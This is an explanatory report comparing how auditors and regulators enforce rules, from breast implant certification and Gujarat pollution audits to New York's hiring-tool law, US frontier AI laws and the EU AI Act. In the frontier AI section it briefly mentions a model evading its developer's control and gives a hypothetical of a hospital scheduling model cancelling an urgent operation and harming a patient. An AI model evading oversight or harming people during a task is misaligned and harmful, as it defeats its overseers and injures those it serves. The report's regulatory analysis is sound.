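
The directive set out the duties of notified bodies but did not specify whether careless ones had to compensate patients. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable, whether or not PIP had deceived it. When the National Law Review published *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, German courts had all reached the opposite result.

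Elisabeth Schmitt, one of the German claimants, had received PIP implants in 2008 and sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that unannounced visits, product tests and a proper review of PIP's business records could have exposed the fraud. Two courts dismissed her claim, ruling that TÜV Rheinland had to inspect PIP's quality system but not the materials it used, according to *PIP silicone breast implants*, an account by the German law firm Noerr. The Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required.

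The Court of Justice replied in February 2017, in *Schmitt* (C-219/15), that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. Palmer and Campbell (2017) note in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the judges confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect end users, but left national courts to decide whether patients could sue them. National law had to treat such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and could not make them practically impossible.

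| Date | Court | Result for TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | Liable |
| January 2014 | Appeal court, Zweibrücken | Not liable |
| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Not liable |
| June 2017 | Germany's highest civil court | Not liable to Schmitt |
| October 2018 | France's highest civil court | 2015 ruling overturned |
| February 2020 | Germany's highest civil court | Liability possible; case sent back to Nuremberg |
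| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Liable |
| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | Liable from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | France's highest civil court | Liability upheld; damages partly reopened |

The table shows only a partial contrast between strict French judges and lenient German ones. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reached opposite results six years apart, and the German position softened in 2020.

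#### Two routes to compensation

Part of the split came from national liability law. The French civil code makes anyone whose fault harms another person pay for the damage, so French judges could directly consider whether TÜV Rheinland had been careless. A German claimant first had to find a legal basis for holding a certifier liable to a patient it had never dealt with.

The 2020 German case tested two such bases. A health insurer wanted TÜV Rheinland to repay €50,287 that it had spent on further operations for 26 women. It argued that the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland also protected patients. The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed, because PIP had signed the contract to get its products onto the market. The insurer also argued that TÜV Rheinland had broken a law meant to protect patients, which is a ground for damages in German law. The appeal court in Nuremberg had ruled that the rules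 on notified bodies were not meant to protect patients. The Bundesgerichtshof held that they were, and sent the case back to Nuremberg for reconsideration.

German law therefore no longer rules out a patient's claim against a careless certifier. The federal judges did not decide whether TÜV Rheinland had been careless, because the Nuremberg court had considered the question irrelevant.

#### The missing gel

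The other part of the split was about evidence. After the *Schmitt* ruling, a claimant had to show that there had been warning signs. In *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), the Bundesgerichtshof rejected Schmitt's claim because the lower courts had found no such signs.

French judges had the results of a criminal investigation. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, describes the findings. PIP's purchases of the approved Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought none, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants. PIP removed its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but did not falsify the figures for Nusil. Auditors who examined the purchasing department in November 2004 could have seen that the main ingredient was missing.

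TÜV Rheinland replied that it had to investigate further only if it knew of warning signs, and that it knew of none. It argued that an auditor could have found the gap only by picking out one gel among many raw materials, calculating how much the year's implants needed, and allowing for old stock and cancelled orders. It added that between 2002 and 2007 PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than those of other manufacturers.

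The Cour de cassation was not persuaded. The certifier's own staff had told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. The court accepted that the missing purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, and that such a visit would have exposed the fraud. Asking Nusil about its deliveries would also have exposed it. A full year without any purchase of the main ingredient is hard to overlook in an audit of purchasing, even though hindsight makes anomalies look more obvious than they were.

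French courts also disagreed about when the liability began. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence dated it from April 2001. Its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) admitted 13,456 claimants and rejected another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had the certified model. The Paris court counted only the period from September 2006 to April 2010, a limit that affected several hundred of about 2,500 women, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. In 2023 the Cour de cassation said the April 2001 date made no sense, since the fraud had started in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the anomaly in November 2004. It sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon. In a companion ruling, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), it also overturned part of the Paris judgment.

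The common interpretation from Luxembourg brought the courts closer. By 2020 judges in both countries were asking whether warning signs existed, and they differed mainly in the facts before them. But agreement on that question took years, and the rulings concern carelessness. They do not establish that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with PIP to keep its fees.

### A fake hip for sale

In 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested more directly whether certifiers were too eager for business. Their reporters invented an all-metal artificial hip based on a real model that its manufacturer had recalled for safety reasons. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012).

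Certifiers in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave the hip implant provisional approval, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. One representative said they were on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'. The fee depended on whether the product passed, which gave the certifier a financial reason to approve it. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes a meeting in Seoul where reporters posing as staff of a Chinese company discussed a European licence.

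The investigation shows that a manufacturer could find welcoming certifiers, but not how common they were. Reporters chose whom to approach and which remarks to publish. The approval was also provisional, not a certificate, and a full review might still have exposed the hip's faults. The Hungarian government's *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* disputed the newspaper's account of Hungary. Officials there found that the notified bodies had issued no certificate, signed no contract and made no offer. But their own government supervised those bodies, so their findings aren't independent either.

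#### Fewer certifiers and stricter rules

From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states joined national authorities' inspections of notified bodies. That year the Commission recommended unannounced visits and advised auditors to compare the quantity of key materials bought with the number of finished products, a check that would have exposed PIP. Some notified bodies lost their authorisation or gave it up, and within a few years fewer than 60 of the 78 remained.

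A 2017 EU regulation replaced the directive and has applied since May 2021. It made every notified body apply again for the right to certify devices, and a joint team of European assessors takes part in each decision. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their products. A manufacturer must also disclose whether another notified body has refused its application, which makes it harder to keep applying to different bodies until one accepts.

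About 50 notified bodies had qualified under the regulation by 2025, down from 78. The drop is only a rough sign of higher standards, because Britain's notified bodies lost their EU role after Brexit and others may have left because of the cost. The shortage of certifiers helped persuade the EU to let many older certificates run until 2027 or 2028. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

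### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's pollution audits had a similar conflict of interest. Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board. The rules seemed strict. An auditor could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off an auditor for false reports.

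The factories, the auditors and the Board all thought the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently inventing measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a new system with the Board over two years. The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen by lot, under the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Four things changed for the first group:

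- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

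To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the re-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the difference by that pollutant's standard deviation to put the pollutants on the same scale. They then averaged the results. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the re-checks on average.

#### What happened to the reports

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit, while re-checks of the same factories found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance without looking suspicious.

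For all pollutants together, the estimates imply these figures:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| False reports of compliance (difference) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new one, so the change was not simply due to honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. A stricter comparison that also used the re-checks showed an effect in the same direction, but it was less certain.

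This result is unusually strong evidence that incentives affect what auditors report. The pollution limits, the state and often the audit firm were the same, so neither the legal text nor a firm's culture can explain why its reports changed. The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the first group got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect.

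#### What happened to the pollution

Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the four economists' own research network, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. But most of the cut was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depended partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

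The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. The Board's enforcement pattern explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a factory exceeded it by less than 50%. More accurate audits therefore gave the worst polluters a much stronger reason to clean up than moderate ones, and changed behaviour only to the extent that the Board was prepared to act on the results.

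Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300. They warned that the effects might weaken after two years, for example if the engineers doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

The Board approved a version of the new system in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of development evaluations. Software now assigns the auditors, and the factories pay a fixed fee. In August 2025 India's government adopted random assignment nationally in the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Notification S.O. 3973(E)* (2025). But the national rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still mentions audits that a project's owner assigns. If owners can use that clause to choose their auditors for compulsory audits, the old conflict of interest will return.

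### From smokestacks to technical certificates

Random assignment alone would probably not have exposed PIP. The company was deceiving its auditor and did not need a lenient one, so any certifier that announced its visits would have seen the approved gel. Of the measures tried in Gujarat, the unannounced re-check would have been the most useful. Auditors there also arranged their visits in advance, and only the engineers who repeated the auditors' readings came without warning.

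Re-checks work best when there is a right answer to compare with. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, and a laboratory can determine which gel is in an implant. It is much harder to re-check a judgment that the clinical evidence for a new hip implant is sufficient, or that a company manages its risks well. Competent assessors may disagree about such judgments. American bank examiners, for example, disagreed most often about the quality of management. In these cases, an accuracy bonus would reward certifiers for guessing the re-checker's opinion.

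Certifiers of complex products are also less interchangeable than pollution auditors. A random draw could send a heart valve to a certifier that mainly knows hip implants, so an authority would have to draw from a short list of qualified certifiers. For high-risk devices, or the AI systems that need a notified body under the AI Act, that list might contain only two or three. Learning how a complicated client works also takes a lot of work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

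An authority could let manufacturers keep choosing their certifiers and adopt only the re-checks, for example by buying certified implants from hospitals and testing them. That would be easier to introduce, but Duflo and colleagues expect re-checks alone to have a weak effect, since a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. The effect would probably be stronger if certifiers lost their authorisation after repeated failures, because a lenient certifier would then risk its whole business to please one manufacturer.

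## AI laws in American cities and states

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers choose and pay the auditors, much as Gujarat's factories once chose their pollution auditors. The city's enforcement agency reviewed a group of companies under the law, and state auditors re-examined the same companies under it in 2025.

California, New York State and Illinois have also passed laws for developers of the most powerful AI models. The three laws are very similar, but two of them do not take effect until January 2027, so most of the evidence about them is not yet available.

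### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

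The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing that number, although the employer may then face a claim under other laws.

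Employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers them, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the DCWP's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

Suppose two banks rent the same program for scoring CVs. The first bases 40% of its hiring decision on the score, 35% on an interview and 25% on a written test. The second gives the score and the interview 50% each. Only the first bank needs an audit, because its score counts for more than any other single factor. Nobody outside the second bank can easily check how it really uses the score.

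NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reports that an earlier draft of the rules covered most automated hiring tools. It also quotes an auditor who says many employers consider themselves exempt because their tools don't entirely replace human decisions. That reading is wrong because the law also covers tools that substantially assist a decision.

### Few published audits

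Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law a few months after it took effect. They had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. They may not have used such tools, may have decided that their tools were not covered, or may have posted reports where the students couldn't find them. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest were required to. The sample also consisted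 largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ among other employers.

The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a poor result. One continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone win a much larger discrimination claim. The published audits may therefore be skewed towards favourable results.

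By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits, but these covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. They also showed how missing data could hide a poor result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and none of them advanced. If all 40 were women, the rate for women would be 45 in 140, or 0.32, and the ratio would fall to 0.64.

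The city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Two careful auditors could therefore report different results for the same tool, and an employer could hire whichever auditor it expected to be more favourable.

### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

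The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the DCWP's enforcement in December 2025. The DCWP had examined the bias audits that 32 companies posted and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same group and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, also gives the figure of 17, though their firm advises employers on bias audits and benefits from stricter enforcement.

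The DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but it used neither. The state auditors' findings concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results.

The counts are not perfectly comparable. Several of the 17 problems may have come from one company, and nobody has established that any of them was a breach. The state auditors were looking for weaknesses in the DCWP's work, so they had a reason to include doubtful cases, while the DCWP had a reason to leave them out. Still, a superficial review is the most likely explanation for much of the gap, because the DCWP did not use its own procedure.

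Both counts also leave out the employers most likely to be breaking the law, those that use a covered tool but publish no audit. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union.

The DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such employers. Three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports two genuine complaints in two years. The DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but so few complaints are weak evidence of compliance because candidates rarely know how an employer used their score.

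Sources disagree about whether the DCWP can investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no such power, while the Comptroller's office concluded that the agency could look for violations proactively but rarely did.

#### Money, skill and habit

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga told the City Council that the DCWP, which she then led, was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She also described an "education-first approach". In 2024 the DCWP had only 40 people to handle thousands of complaints and hundreds of investigations, according to Documented's *Mamdani’s Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency* (2026).

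A staff shortage could easily explain why the DCWP did not search for violators. It does less to explain the review of the 32 companies, since the DCWP already had the workbook and could have asked another city office for help. As with American bank examiners and Central European labour inspectors, skill and procedure seem to have mattered as well as the number of staff.

In its reply to the Comptroller, the DCWP fully accepted 10 of 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the problems the state auditors found.

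Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and put Sam Levine, a former Federal Trade Commission official, in charge of the DCWP. Levine quickly sued a food delivery platform and reached a settlement of more than $5 million with others. Gibson Dunn's April review, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), lists no actions under Local Law 144. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November, Levine's priorities included algorithmic decisions and the DCWP had a new research and analytics division. The firm advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

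The DCWP already has its new commissioner, Levine, but the 180 extra staff the mayor has promised will arrive over three years. If enforcement of Local Law 144 rises before most of them start, Levine is the more likely cause, whereas a rise that comes only as they arrive would suggest that staffing matters more. The two effects can't be fully separated, because Levine also decides what the new staff work on.

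### Three similar laws for frontier AI

The state laws concern frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does most of Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

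All three require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes New York's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a model that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model might contribute by helping someone build a biological weapon, for example, or by evading its developer's control.

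| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | Where outcomes could diverge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Enforcement only |
| Large developers | Annual revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Enforcement only |
| Safety framework | Required | Required from 2027 | Required from 2028 | Text (start date); otherwise enforcement |
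| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Text |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Text |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 | Text |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Same as New York | Text for repeat violations; otherwise enforcement |
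| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Enforcement only |

The Illinois penalties and audit dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the later start for the state's frameworks comes from Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Some differences in wording may matter little. A developer that identifies a critical incident at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 will have until Thursday morning to tell New York and Illinois, but until 16 March to tell California. Once it has written the report, it will probably send it to all three states, so the stricter deadline would in practice apply in all three.

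Identical wording could cause more disagreement. New York's definition of a critical safety incident includes losing control of a frontier model when this causes death or bodily injury. Suppose a model running a hospital's schedule cancels an urgent operation and the patient is harmed. One attorney general might say the hospital had lost control of the model, while another might call it an ordinary software error that nobody had to report. The laws also leave officials to decide whether a framework is good enough and how large a penalty to seek.

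#### Coverage and secrecy

Frontier developers will have less room than New York City's employers to argue that the law does not cover them. Whether a developer is covered depends on computing power and revenue, which it can calculate, rather than on how much weight a manager gives a score. New York also requires large developers to register with the state.

However, the problem of null compliance could reappear with incident reports, because California and New York both exempt them from their public records laws. If no incident becomes public, outsiders will not know whether nothing happened, a developer failed to report an incident, or officials received a report and decided not to act.

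The same secrecy makes SB 53's first year hard to judge, because California could have received reports without any case becoming public. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the reports without naming the developers. The reporting duties in New York and Illinois have not begun.

New York is still building its enforcement staff. Its AI office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration in November, and a week later the Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will send incident reports to an emergency agency as well as its Attorney General. Officials used to floods and power cuts may view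 an AI incident differently from officials at a financial regulator, even before a lawyer decides whether anyone broke the law.

The Illinois audits will create the same conflict of interest seen with breast implants and hiring tools, because each developer must hire its own auditor. The law sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Publication should make a lenient auditor easier to spot, but only if somebody with enough access checks the work.

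### Federal attempts to override state laws

A federal law could override state AI laws before comparing them produces much evidence. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has opposed each federal attempt to override these laws since then, and argues that no president or agency can erase them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a federal agency can sometimes override one if Congress has given it the authority.

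In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would also require leading AI developers to be audited twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

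The override would apply to state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would therefore probably suspend much of the three frontier laws but leave Local Law 144 in place, because that law regulates employers who use AI tools rather than the companies that develop them.

Congress had not overridden state AI laws by early December 2026. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the Democrats' victory in the November elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the three state laws as "essentially a national framework" already. That fairly describes the laws' text, but three attorneys general will enforce them, whereas the EU has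 given the equivalent task to one central office.

### What to look for in 2027

The most useful evidence would come from several states judging the same document or incident. A developer will probably publish one safety framework for the whole country. If New York's Attorney General calls it inadequate and California's accepts it, the difference is unlikely to come from the wording. Illinois can't be included in that comparison until its framework rules take effect in 2028.

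New York and Illinois have the same deadline for reporting incidents and the same maximum penalties, so their responses to late reports can be compared. If a developer reports an incident to both states a week late, and one seeks a large fine while the other sends a warning, they will have diverged on the remedy. Observers would first need to check that the states had not agreed to let one act for both, since attorneys general often coordinate their cases against large companies.

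Total numbers of reports or fines would be as poor a guide here as they are for the GDPR, partly because California's law started a year earlier and has a longer deadline.

New York City could run a simpler test by applying the DCWP's workbook to the audits the agency had already reviewed. Some employers have since replaced their old audits at the same web address, but Gerchick and colleagues saved permanent copies of those they found. If the DCWP now identified about 17 problems, its earlier result would have come from a poor review. If it still identified only one, the DCWP and the state auditors would have to explain which parts of the law they read differently.

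## The EU AI Act and its national enforcers

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so the same wording applies directly in all 27 member states, but two levels of government enforce it. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, the finished products that employers, hospitals and the public use.

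The Act sorts uses of AI by risk, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. It bans nine practices, including the untargeted collection of pictures from the internet to build facial recognition databases, as Clearview does. It allows high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, if the provider meets requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and other matters. For some other systems, the Act requires only transparency. A chatbot, for example, must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine.

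In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half of them apply the AI Act. Schrepel concludes that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules do.

### Who supervises a hiring tool

In July 2026, Regulation 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) changed how the Act divides supervision between the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the AI Office has exclusive power over an AI system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. Exceptions cover AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The AI Office also supervises systems that form part of a very large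 online platform or search engine.

| Hiring tool | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises an employer using the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on the provider's own model | AI Office | National authority |
| Runs on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| Forms part of a very large online platform | AI Office | National authority |
| Runs on the provider's own model and selects the provider's own staff | AI Office | AI Office |

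Two competing tools that rank applicants for similar jobs in the same city may therefore have different supervisors. Once the high-risk rules apply, researchers could compare the two supervisors much as they compared federal and state bank examiners. The comparison would be weaker because providers choose which model to use, whereas banks were assigned examiners by a schedule. A provider that preferred its national authority could switch to another company's model, though the model's quality and price will usually matter more.

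### One tool in two countries

A small Spanish company might build CV-sorting software on another company's model and supply it to employers in Dublin and Milan. According to a table kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, Ireland has spread market surveillance over 15 existing bodies, while Italy has given it to the National Cybersecurity Agency. Authorities in the two countries would apply the same text to the same software, but they could disagree at every step.

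| Step | Question for officials | Lenient answer | Strict answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Is the tool high-risk? | No, it only files CVs for a recruiter to read | Yes, it profiles applicants |
| Start date | Does an update bring an older tool under the rules? | No, the update is minor | Yes, the design has changed significantly |
| Opening a case | Does one rejected applicant's complaint justify an investigation? | No, a letter is enough | Yes, officials request the training data |
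| Breach | Has the provider done enough to prevent bias? | Yes, it tested for bias and recorded the results | No, it should have reduced the difference it found |
| Remedy | What should follow? | A warning | A fine and withdrawal from the market |
| Appeal | Was the decision lawful? | The national court annuls it | The national court upholds it |

The Act exempts a tool in its high-risk categories if the tool poses no significant risk and does not profile people. Providers decide for themselves whether a tool qualifies, but they must document their assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it. Employers in New York City have similar freedom to decide that Local Law 144 does not apply to them.

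The start date may matter even more. If a provider puts a tool on the market before the high-risk rules begin to apply, it can keep selling copies without meeting them unless the design changes significantly. Software companies update their products often, so whether a tool stays exempt depends on which changes officials consider significant. One authority might count retraining the tool on new CVs, while another might count only a new purpose. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

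The AI Act does not require outside certification of a hiring tool before it goes on sale. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, only biometric systems can need it. A national official may therefore be the first outsider to examine a hiring tool. Suppose the tool advances 50% of male applicants and 42% of female applicants, so the women's rate is 84% of the men's. That would pass the American four-fifths rule of thumb, but the AI Act sets no such ratio, so officials in Dublin and Milan would each have to decide whether the provider should have done more.

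They would also apply different penalty rules, because each member state writes its own, and these may include warnings as well as fines. For breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to smaller ones, so a Spanish company with a turnover of €40 million could be fined at most €1.2 million.

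Outcomes could also differ if the employer in Milan were the city government because, as under the GDPR, each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies. The AI Act's rule on this appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act.

The Act has a procedure for correcting some of these differences. Italian officials need not wait for Spain before acting against a dangerous tool, because the Act has no lead authority of the kind that slowed the GDPR cases in Ireland. If they order the tool off the Italian market, they must inform the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the other countries must act too. If somebody does, the Commission decides whether the order was justified. But the procedure starts only when an authority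 takes action, so other countries have no decision to object to if Irish officials close a case after sending an informal letter.

### How ready the member states are

Member states had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. Market surveillance authorities check AI systems, and notifying authorities approve and monitor the notified bodies that certify some of these systems. Each country also needs a single point of contact for the public and other governments. In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted only eight such contacts on the European Commission's list. That list, on the page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marked three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision.

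The list was an unreliable measure of readiness. It gave no contact for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, although the Future of Life Institute found that all four had named authorities. It presented Latvia's contact as final, but the Institute had found only a ministry report recommending one. Like the Commission's figures on labour directives, the list depended on what governments reported.

By the Institute's count on 17 June 2026, nine countries had named both kinds of authority. Another 12 had named one or at least announced a plan, and six had named neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Some countries were close to a decision. Poland's lower house passed its bill that month, and Germany's was before parliament. By July, the *Single Point of Contact* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, described the work of a German contact point.

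#### What a designation leaves out

Denmark is one of the nine countries counted as ready, yet in August it had no supervisor for the transparency rules that had just taken effect. The Danish law of May 2025 named three authorities to supervise banned AI practices, as the responsible minister explained in *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (Stage Olsen, 2025). A second bill would have covered other parts of the Act, but it lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that the ministry expected to reintroduce it as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year, which began in October. Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, pointed out that anyone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. A business group objected that companies, unlike the government, could not postpone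 compliance.

Ireland named its authorities on time but took longer to prepare the law they need. In September 2025 the government announced that Ireland was among the few countries fully ready to enforce the Act (Euronews, 2025). Five months later it published the outline of an enforcement bill, according to William Fry's *Ireland Publishes Blueprint For National AI Enforcement* (2026). Ireland also planned a central AI office to coordinate the 15 authorities.

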